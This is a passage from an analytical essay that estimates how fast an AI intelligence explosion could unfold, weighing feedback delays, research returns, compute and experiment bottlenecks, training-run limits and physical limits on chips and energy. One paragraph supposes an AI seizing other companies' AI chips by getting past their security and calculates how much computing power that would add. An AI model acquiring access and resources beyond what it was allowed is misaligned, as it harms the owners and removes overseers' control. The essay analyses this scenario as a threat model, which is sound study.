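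This seems right to me about scaffolds, as far as anyone can judge, but it leaves room for surprises in between. An AI that could make large, lasting changes to its own weights in an hour would have a short loop that affected nearly everything. How short the important loops could become in practice depends on computing power, experiments and physical equipment.

### What delays do to the models

Two other papers from 2026 add a delay to continuous equations and get results close to Ord's. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines a reproduction number as the ratio of how much extra research an improvement makes possible to how much harder it makes the next one. Like Yudkowsky's k for nuclear fission, this number must be above one for small gains to grow from cycle to cycle.

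How quickly they grow depends on the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. Putting in more research speeds things up only so far, because the growth rate of a small gain can't exceed

ln(R) / τ

where R is the reproduction number and τ is the delay. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the gain at most doubles every six months, even with an unlimited number of researchers. A delay of a week would let it double weekly. The only ways past the limit are a larger R and a shorter cycle.

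Burtsev also ran scenarios with a fixed six-month delay. In the most extreme one, AI goes from his threshold for human-level ability to his threshold for superintelligence in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years if AI doesn't help with research. He chose the thresholds and the strength of the feedback for illustration, so the dates mean very little. But the step takes less time than a single delay. A delay limits how often gains can feed back, but a large gain already under way can still arrive quickly.

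Li and colleagues found that if improvements take any fixed time to feed back, however short, ability can't become infinite in a finite time. With the same estimates that put infinity 16.65 months away, the logarithm of ability eventually grows by a factor of about 1.39 per delay. Squaring the AI's ability, for example from a thousand to a million, then takes a little over two delays. With a six-month delay, that would be about 13 months instead of 32 days.

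### Four phases

If rounds have a minimum length, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AIs take over more of the work, the rounds shorten and the percentage growth rate climbs. Then the rounds reach their minimum length. If each still improves the AI by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Eventually improvements run out and growth levels off.

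In the example with a one-week floor, the acceleration lasts just under a year. From the sixth round onwards, ability doubles every week. This growth is exponential and stays finite, but it still multiplies ability about a thousandfold every ten weeks. At that pace, ability would increase more than four thousand trillion times in a year, so growth would probably level off before long.

The simplest equation for levelling off subtracts a term that starts small and grows:

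dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling on the AI's ability. When ability is 1 per cent of K, the AI improves at 99 per cent of its original percentage rate. At half of K the rate is half the original, and at K it is zero.

Ord lists several possible ceilings that might be much lower than the perfect intelligence people often imagine. Neural networks may fall well short of the best way to use a given amount of computing, and silicon chips may fall short of the best possible hardware. The available data may not contain what an AI needs to learn some skills. The process might also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. These limits affect Yudkowsky's claim about the size of an explosion more than his claim about its speed, because it could be over in weeks and still stop far below what he described.

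Slow enough rounds would not make things safe either. In Ord's example, AI research runs ten times as fast as it would with people alone. The curve keeps its ordinary shape, but people have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### What is A, anyway?

Every number so far depends on ability being something that can double, and it isn't obvious that it can. It would be strange to say that an engineer is three times as intelligent as her ten-year-old son. Thorstad starts *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* by requiring anyone who predicts a singularity to name the quantity that will accelerate, which turns out to be hard to do.

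Whether progress in chess programs looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, plotted the programs' ratings from the 1980s onwards and found a remarkably straight line over more than thirty years, although computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially. But a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so the same programs improved exponentially on the odds scale. Both scales are valid, but only the straight line in ratings looks like a serious problem for an intelligence explosion.

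The same disagreement turns up in arguments about AI as a whole. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Bostrom inferred from past progress that intelligence had been doubling every 18 months, while Thorstad thinks better hardware has historically produced less than linear growth in intelligence. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on what every machine ever built could do.

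If ability passes every finite level by some date, so do its logarithm and its square root. Switching between these scales therefore changes the exponent r, but not whether or when there is an infinity. An AI with r = 2 on one scale has r = 3 if you measure the square root of its ability, and r = 1.5 if you measure the square. A thousandfold increase on the original scale is only about 32-fold on the square-root scale, so the one-day step in my table is only as meaningful as the scale used to measure ability.

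Some scores can even reach infinity without the AI becoming infinitely able. One is the average number of tasks attempted per mistake, which is already infinite for a pocket calculator that never gets a sum wrong. An AI that gets 99 per cent of tasks right scores 100, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right scores 1,000. A graph of this score would rise without limit as the AI improved from 99.9 to 100 per cent.

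Ord warns that METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress based on how long a task takes a skilled person, is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the sorts of computer task in METR's collection, however long they were, but it might still learn slowly from new examples or lack originality. Measures of efficiency have a related weakness. Unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work where nobody has a clear way to mark the answers, because much recent training relies on answers that a program can check.

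An explosion in progress is also harder to recognise from measurements. Past data can't show whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the equation. Progress can flatten out after a year that looks explosive or take off after one that looks dull.

Even the easier task of noticing acceleration takes a while. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell a steady rate from an accelerating one. Suppose each improvement adds 10 per cent, growth follows their illustrative estimates, and the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error. Their approximate formula gives about 29 improvements. By that point the AI is about sixteen times as capable as at the start, and about eleven of the seventeen months before the expected explosion have passed. This observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows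 in advance exactly what acceleration would look like, whereas real observers have to rely on evidence such as benchmark scores and press releases.

Generation time avoids much of this trouble because it is measured in days and doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training that uses automatically checked answers. If the generation time of an important loop fell from six months to six weeks and then to six days, that would be a clearer warning than another record test score.

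## Would computing power and experiments hold it back?

A software intelligence explosion is runaway progress from better algorithms, without more chips. It is the most likely route to a fast FOOM because a company can start using better software almost at once, while new chip factories take years to build. But AI researchers need chips to test ideas and train models, and an AI that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for those tests and training runs to finish.

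### One round of research

A round of AI research starts with an idea, followed by code, small experiments, a large training run and tests of the new model. Faster thinking would shorten some of these steps much more than others.

The time needed to come up with the idea and write the code would fall to almost nothing. An AI could also plan experiments and read the results faster, but training would take as long as before on the same chips, both for a small model that needs two days and for the large run. Testing would speed up only in part, because although a computer can mark a set of programming problems in minutes, some trials require people to use the model for a month.

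Suppose a round takes 100 days, with 60 days of thinking and coding, 30 of experiments and training, and 10 of other waiting, perhaps for chips to become available or for a manager's approval. If an AI does the thinking and coding a thousand times faster, the 60 days shrink to about an hour and a half. The whole round still takes about 40 days, so it is only 2.5 times as fast, and doing the thinking and coding a million times faster would barely change that.

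The figures are made up, but they show roughly what a FOOM in a week would require. If an AI doubled its ability in each round, a thousandfold gain would take ten rounds, so each round would have to take under 17 hours. The 40 days of experiments, training and waiting would have to become about sixty times shorter.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI system of the same name, gives a rough picture of how people and AI now divide the work. AI took part in 713 of the 739 tasks for which participants gave a clear answer. People mostly asked it to run training-and-testing cycles, fix failed experiments, prepare data and report progress. They seldom let it decide what to study. AI therefore already does a lot of the coding and monitoring, but this doesn't speed up the chips that run the experiments.

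### Millions of researchers on the same chips

Even so, a company with AI researchers could have an enormous number of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's chips can produce roughly ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing one by the other gives

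10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers

The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

Those twenty million AIs would have to share the chips that a few thousand people now use for experiments. If the company had 2,000 human researchers, each AI would get a ten-thousandth of the computing power each person had. The AIs also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments unless the company cuts another use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for experiments, for running AIs and for training as separate inputs, along with human labour and data, because a shortage of any one could slow progress.

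Some models of an intelligence explosion leave out most of these limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but explicitly sets aside shortages of computing power for training and experiments. Such a model can show that an explosion wouldn't stop for lack of human researchers, but it can't rule out that a shortage of chips might stop it.

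### Do the ideas get harder too quickly?

Even with unlimited chips, the difficulty of improving software might grow faster than the AI workforce. Researchers measure this by how many times software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AIs do all the research, progress speeds up if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Papers often call the number *r*. It equals λ/β in Jones's equation and is different from the exponent in the power-law equation, though the threshold for both is 1.

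Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied this question in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), using the history of several kinds of software. In computer vision, which teaches computers to recognise what is in a picture, they estimated returns of about 1.4, meaning that each doubling of the number of researchers went with about 1.4 doublings in how efficiently programs could learn. They found that runaway returns were possible, but the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on the same line of work to argue that fully automated AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion.

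Davidson then made a more detailed estimate with Tom Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). They started from the computer vision figure and adjusted it five times.

| Adjustment | Estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AIs | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
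| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger hardware to find easy improvements for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate of 1.2 is barely above the dividing line, and each adjustment is partly a guess. Without the first adjustment, which doubles the estimate, the result would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that progress would speed up at about 60 per cent.

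Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three, the 90 per cent range also includes values well below one. The data come from years when companies were buying far more chips, so some of the apparent software progress may have depended on the extra hardware. With a fixed stock of chips, the returns could be lower.

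Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They don't account for any shortage of chips for experiments.

These sources aren't independent. Eth and Davidson co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, and nearly everyone in the debate uses the same few sets of historical data. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise.

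### How many years could fit into one?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking as before. In their median case, software progress becomes only eight times faster.

They arrived at this figure by comparing several rough methods. Five AI researchers considered the same scenario, and their answers implied a tenfold speed-up when they estimated the total directly and a 28-fold speed-up when they estimated its sources separately. A simple economic formula gave a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker AIs would already have found many of the easy improvements. Their range was 2-fold to 32-fold.

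They then ran the simulation many times with different values for the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the amount of improvement still possible. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in at least ten. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. Three years is roughly the gap between OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

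Most of that speed comes from the jump at the start rather than from a runaway loop. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling of software quality takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before, so after ten doublings the next takes about 71 per cent as long as the first. With the figures that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, so after ten the next takes only about 7 per cent as long as the first. The two papers estimate similar returns, about 1.2 and 1.4, but differ greatly on how much extra researchers speed up progress. So people can agree that progress would accelerate but disagree about whether anyone would have time to react.

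Davidson and Houlden think that, averaged over a year, progress "won't be 30X faster absent a major paradigm shift". Even at thirty times the recent pace, a week would bring about seven months of progress. That is very fast, but far short of the leap of decades that Yudkowsky described. He could answer that he expects a major shift in method, and a model that continues recent trends can't rule that out.

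The simulation keeps the number of chips fixed, but a real company would probably keep buying more, which would speed up progress. It also assumes that nobody slows the work by pausing to understand what the AIs are doing, check that it is safe or get legal advice.

### Can extra thinking replace chips?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. A delivery firm with ten vans gains very little from hiring a thousand drivers, because each van needs only one at a time, but a builder can dig a trench with either one mechanical digger or a crowd of people with shovels. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of machines, and firms respond by using 2 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If firms can't change the mix at all, it is zero.

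For AI research, the question is whether thinking can replace chips, as a digger can replace shovels, or whether each needs the other, as vans need drivers. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below one, a fixed supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however much thinking is added. Davidson and Houlden assume that it is exactly one, which means there is no maximum speed but each further gain takes much more thinking. If thinking and chips matter equally, a hundred times as much thinking with the same chips makes research ten times as fast.

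Even if there is a maximum speed, it might be very high. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives a limit of only about twofold. So we can't infer much about the speed of an explosion just from knowing that there is a bottleneck.

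Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 data points, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that would suggest chips can do some of the work of people.

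In Whitfill and Wu's simplest model, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace computing power and a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. But AI models also grew enormously during those years, so an experiment on a nearly full-sized model became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, which counts how many such experiments a company can afford instead of how much computing power it has. That model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which can't be distinguished from zero. If that is right, extra thinking is useless without more full-scale experiments.

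With the higher value, software progress could run away if the returns to research are high enough. With the lower one, it could run away only if improvements became so much easier to find as software improved that a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Neither result is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they admit this could make the estimate badly wrong. Taken literally, the estimate would also imply that the many researchers these companies hired added nothing, which is hard to believe.

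The first result is also less solid than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold under which chips impose a maximum speed. The margin of error is wide enough that the true value could be above or below 1.

Over the field's history, the amount of computing power per researcher has changed by factors of thousands without either researchers or computing power becoming a hard limit. This is evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution between the two. It is much weaker evidence about full-scale experiments, which have become more expensive as models have grown.

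### Do researchers need full-scale experiments?

People who expect a software intelligence explosion propose several ways to cope with a shortage of chips. The simplest is to run smaller experiments. If tests on a model a thousandth of the usual size reliably predicted the results at full size, a company could run a thousand times as many. Researchers already do some of this with scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model will perform as it grows.

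AIs might also choose their experiments better. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. If nine out of ten experiments failed, an AI that avoided those nine would need a tenth of the chips to make the same discovery. It could also find bugs before a run began and stop hopeless runs early.

More efficient software would also let the same chips do more work. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent, which would save about 22 hours on a 90-day run. A company could use that time for another experiment, and many such improvements would allow a lot of extra testing.

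AI researchers don't seem to think progress depends on chips alone. According to Davidson and Houlden, researchers interviewed for the 2025 forecast *AI 2027* thought they would progress about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. This suggests people can adapt quite well, but the figure is only a guess. It also assumes they keep a tenth of their chips, while the AIs in the earlier example would each have only a ten-thousandth.

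Small experiments can also be misleading. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than small ones. A laboratory that tested it only on small models might have decided it wasn't worth pursuing. An AI that relied on small tests could discard its best ideas, or spend months on ideas that stop working at full size.

More efficient software doesn't solve this problem if progress depends on the number of full-scale tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that software that makes experiments twice as efficient usually makes the main training run twice as efficient too. The company can then train a better model on the same chips, but testing an idea on a model like that still takes the same share of its chips as before.

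A single improvement in forecasting from small tests wouldn't cause runaway growth either. Going from full-sized tests to tests a thousandth of the size would greatly speed up research, but only once. For chips to stop limiting progress, AIs would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as their models improved. Nobody knows whether they could, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. A laboratory could learn a lot by giving similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress.

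In the 100-day example, if smaller and better-chosen experiments cut the 30 days of experiments and training to three, the round would take about 13 days, nearly eight times faster than at the start. Ten of those days would be other waiting, so improving the experiments further would help little unless the company also changed how it works.

### How short could a training run be?

Large training runs can take three months or more, so an AI that needed a new one for every improvement would have to wait at least that long between improvements. It could avoid this wait by improving an existing model, for example by giving it better tools or extra training on particular skills. Nobody knows how much the AI could improve this way before it needed a new model.

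A company can also use better software to make its runs shorter. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, the company can train that model in half the time or a better one in the same time. A 90-day run would take less than three days after five such halvings. But the AI could have used those five doublings of efficiency to become more capable instead.

Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in a second version of their simulation, in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. It hardly changed the results. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one was 57 per cent with the trade-off and 56 without it, and the chance of fitting in ten years was 19 per cent with it and 17 without. One reason is that, in their median case, software doubles in quality about five times before its pace of progress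 doubles, so giving up a sixth doubling to shorten the training run has relatively little effect. Training runs can also get longer again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler.

This version assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, but the steps in a run have to happen in order. Each step makes a small adjustment to the model's weights, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. Within each step, thousands of chips divide up the work and then exchange their results. If a run needs a million steps and each takes at least a second, the run will take at least eleven and a half days, however many chips the company has.

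In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that chips in a three-month training run start to waste much of their time waiting for data once the run needs more than about 10^28 calculations, and that the run becomes impossible at about 10^31. Davidson and Houlden assume 10^28 calculations for training the AI that starts their explosion, so a three-month run would already be near the point where chips begin to waste time, and doing it in a week would be much harder.

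Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also described ways to raise the limit. A company might process more data in each step, so that training needs fewer steps, or build models with fewer layers, so that each step finishes sooner. More efficient algorithms would also help by reducing the total calculation. The three-month minimum is therefore not fixed. But Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an explosion. Anyone who expects a FOOM in hours has to explain how an AI could avoid large runs almost entirely.

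### Can an AI learn from its own output?

A self-improving AI also needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI companies already train models partly on text written by other models, and an AI working alone might have little else to learn from.

The computer scientist Hector Zenil argues that a model which learns more and more from its own output must eventually get worse, a decline researchers call model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand documents that a model writes. If its successor trains on a thousand of those documents, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. The successor then has no way to learn it, and neither does any later model that trains only on the successor's writing. Writing more documents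 would slow the loss but wouldn't add any facts that the first model lacked. Small errors also build up because nothing corrects them.

The argument assumes that no new information comes in from outside. This is true of a model that trains only on its own essays, but not of one that can check its work. A program that plays Go against itself learns from who wins, which the rules of the game determine. A model that writes code can run it to see whether it works, discard the code that fails, and train on the rest, which may be better than what it usually writes.

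*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that models improve by training on their own work in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that the method fails where there is no reliable check. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make correct answers worse.

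Zenil's argument rules out an AI that becomes superintelligent just by thinking about what it already knows, but not one that tests its ideas. AI research suits self-improvement fairly well in this respect, because an AI can train a model with its new method and measure whether the model does better. But that experiment takes chips and time.

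## How much would the physical world slow it down?

Known physical limits would hardly slow a FOOM, because computers could improve enormously before reaching them. Factories and power supplies matter much more. A new chip takes months to make and a new chip plant takes years to build, so an AI that improved within weeks would have to use hardware that was already installed. Experiments in chemistry, biology and engineering also take time, but they would delay what an AI could do in the world much more than its progress at AI research.

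### How far computers are from the energy limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer needs to erase one bit, a single 0 or 1. It is

kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The computer gives off this energy as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

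Present-day chips are nowhere near this. NVIDIA gives its Blackwell Ultra chip a top speed of 15 × 10^15 simple four-bit operations a second, at up to 1,400 watts. A watt is one joule a second, so that comes to

15 × 10^15 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 10^13 operations per joule

Each operation uses more energy than erasing 30 million bits would at the theoretical limit. Multiplying two numbers erases more than one bit, so the chip isn't quite as wasteful as that sounds.

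Conventional chips will probably never get close to Landauer's minimum. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added up the energy such a chip has to use. A transistor needs ten to a hundred times the minimum to hold its state reliably. Each operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and the chip also has to charge the wires between them. The three researchers estimated that energy efficiency could reach at most about 200 times that of 2023 chips. The estimate is rough, since their range for the transistors alone spans a factor of more than 3,000.

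The brain runs on about 20 watts. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied its computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match it, given the right software. At that rate, the brain would be about five times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's chip, but the methods he trusts most give estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

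| Computer | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra, four-bit | 10^13 |
| Human brain, on Carlsmith's best guess | 5 × 10^13 |
| Ceiling for conventional chips, from Ho and colleagues | 5 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's limit, with today's kind of multiplying circuit | 5 × 10^17 |
| Landauer's limit, erasing one bit per operation | 3.5 × 10^20 |

Yudkowsky has said that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. A single signal between two neurons releases thousands of molecules, which the cells then use energy to pump back. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, called this badly wrong. He argued that any computer must use energy for reliable signals and for wiring, and that once you count that energy, the brain is already near the limit.

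*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, objects that these energy requirements come from engineering. Moving a bit needs no energy in principle, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, the kind people know how to build. The physicist Jess Riedel also thinks it very unlikely that the brain is near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020).

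Yudkowsky seems to be right about the physics. But Cannell's point matters for speed, because an AI that needs exotic hardware has to get somebody to build that hardware first.

### Lloyd's laptop and the speed of light

Even Landauer's limit can be avoided. It applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by using only steps it can run backwards.

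In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd looked for limits that no design could avoid. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If a one-kilogram laptop could turn all its mass into energy for computing, it could do about 5 × 10^50 operations a second.

The computer would also resemble a small nuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing away the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10^40 operations a second. His operations are simpler than those of NVIDIA's chip, but even if each chip operation required a thousand of them, the chip's speed could double almost seventy times before reaching that level.

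The speed of light is a more practical limit. Light travels about 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of a 2023 AI chip, so the parts of a very fast processor have to be close together. Light crosses a 300-metre data centre in a millionth of a second. A signal in a fast nerve fibre takes about a thousandth of a second to cross a brain, so a computer as large as that data centre could still pass messages between its parts much faster than a brain does.

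Signal delays would slow an AI more if it were spread over the whole planet. Light takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, or 133 there and back. Suppose a training run had a million steps and was split between two sites on opposite sides of the Earth. If each step needed one round trip between the sites, the run would spend about a day and a half waiting for signals. If each step needed a hundred round trips, the wait would be about five months. A company can avoid most of this delay by keeping the chips together.

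In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky accepted that physics limits computing, but said those limits don't affect his basic prediction if they are very high compared with human brains. This leaves open how quickly an AI could approach them. He also mentioned a limit on how much hardware anyone can assemble in a given time, and that limit is not very high at present.

### Chips take months, and plants take years

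Factories cut chips from silicon discs called wafers. An advanced wafer goes through a thousand or more steps and usually spends about three months in the plant. The factory can rush a few urgent wafers by moving them to the front of every queue, but it still has to build up each wafer's layers in order.

After that, somebody has to package, ship and install the chips. This stage can get faster. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took weeks.

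Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could become about 440 times more efficient than Blackwell Ultra before reaching a ceiling, which is nearly nine doublings. If an AI could design each new generation instantly, and each one doubled efficiency, nine generations would still take three years, because each would need three months in the factory and one more for packaging and installation. It would take longer if the existing plants couldn't make every generation.

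New plants take longer. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. An AI could improve the plans and perhaps direct the builders better. But a plant also needs specialised machines, and only one company, ASML, makes the ones that print the finest patterns. Those machines need mirrors and lasers from other firms, which would have to expand as well.

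Memory chips and electricity are also in short supply. SK Hynix, one of the three big makers of memory chips, said in October 2025 that customers had already booked its entire output for 2026. Large gas turbines for power stations often have waiting lists of several years. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that AI chips installed around the world needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City uses. A thousand times as many chips of the same kind would need 10,000 gigawatts, nearly three times the world's average electricity output.

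Even so, the stock of chips is growing very fast. Researchers often count it in H100 equivalents, after the NVIDIA chip that companies used most in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the total had tripled in a year. It also reports that the computing power of the largest single data centre grew nearly ninefold in nineteen months, from 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 690,000 in March 2026.

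But the growth isn't speeding up. Epoch AI finds that the new computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. You would expect this when money is plentiful but factories take time to expand.

If the stock of chips triples every year, it grows by about 2 per cent in a week and ninefold in two years. So for a FOOM in "weeks or hours", the number of chips is practically fixed, and nearly all of the AI's improvement has to come from software. Yudkowsky was also willing to accept two years, which is long enough for new chips to make a real difference.

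Cannell made a similar point in 2023, when someone told him that an AI could "just make more GPUs", the type of chip used for AI. He replied that NVIDIA wasn't yet making a million of its best GPUs a year, and that even a tenfold increase would take time. The increase did take time, but only a few years. Cannell still expects AI progress to be "crazy transformative", though smooth, with a singularity around 2048.

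### How far could an AI get on existing chips?

An AI could also try to use chips that belong to somebody else. The gain would be far smaller now than the 10,000-fold increase Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, so an AI that began on all of OpenAI's chips and took over every other AI chip in the world would have only seven to ten times as much computing power as it started with. Five companies owned 71 per cent of the total, by Epoch AI's count, so the AI would have to get past their security or pay them to use most of the chips.

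Better software might do far more with the same machines. Carlsmith's best guess is that a person's brain does about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years. This is one ten-thousandth of the 10^28 that Davidson and Houlden assumed for training the AI at the start of the intelligence explosion they modeled. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, and at full speed they could do 10^24 operations in about ten minutes.

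This is a good reason not to rely on the slow growth of chip supply to slow an AI down. If someone found a way to learn as efficiently as a child does, the existing chips would be more than enough. But the comparison makes the AI's task look too easy. A baby's brain starts with what evolution built into it, Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, and the steps of a training run have to happen in order. The comparison also shows only that efficient learning is possible, and an AI would still have to discover how to do it.

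One participant in the argument with Cannell described the kind of FOOM that Cannell rejects, in which an AI learns during training to be just as clever on a tiny fraction of its chips, uses the rest for more intelligence, and is a million times more capable by morning. Cannell thinks the brain's software, like its hardware, is reasonably efficient, and that neural networks are already too close to it for such a jump. His software argument is the one that matters here, since the chips wouldn't change overnight, but he admits that it is "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about energy.

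### Knowledge that comes only from experiments

Some facts take time to find out, no matter how well you think. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Engineers can sometimes speed up a test by heating a part so that it ages faster, but they then need to check that heat wears it out in the same way as ordinary use.

A commenter on "Hard Takeoff" complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to sit in a cellar, think, and come up with a theory of everything. The commenter said the AI would have to test its ideas, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example. The example is fair, because physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't know how heavy it would be, and didn't find it until 2012, after they had built a powerful enough machine.

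Yudkowsky argues that people badly overestimate how many experiments a very good reasoner would need, and he is probably right. Suppose one of a million possible catalyst designs works, and we have no evidence about which. Trying them one at a time would take about half a million tests on average, but a reasoner who could devise tests that each rule out half of the remaining designs would need only twenty.

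But even a perfect reasoner needs at least about twenty yes-or-no answers. If each test takes a week and depends on the last result, the search takes twenty weeks. If the AI can plan all twenty in advance and run them side by side, it takes one. An instrument that returns millions of measurements instead of a yes or no could help even more. So the speed of the search depends on how many rounds of experiments it needs, which thinking can reduce, though it can't shorten each round.

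Both sides can cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It can often predict in minutes a shape that might take a laboratory months or years to measure. But it learned to do this from about 170,000 known structures, which experimenters had spent half a century collecting. A superhuman AI might find other collections of data that people have hardly used, but it would still need new experiments wherever nobody had collected the right data.

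AI research has an advantage over chemistry and biology because its experiments run on computers. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best where an AI can check its results reliably. In chemistry and biology, the most reliable check is often a slow physical experiment.

### Could simulation replace the laboratory?

An AI might try to avoid waiting for experiments by simulating them. This is difficult for chaotic systems, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days, and a million times more accurately by about forty. Real weather is probably harder to predict than this, because errors in the smallest eddies grow even faster.

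Much useful engineering doesn't require predictions like this. A pilot can land an aeroplane by correcting course as gusts arrive, without predicting each one. Chaos therefore limits an AI that plans everything in advance more than one that can watch and adjust.

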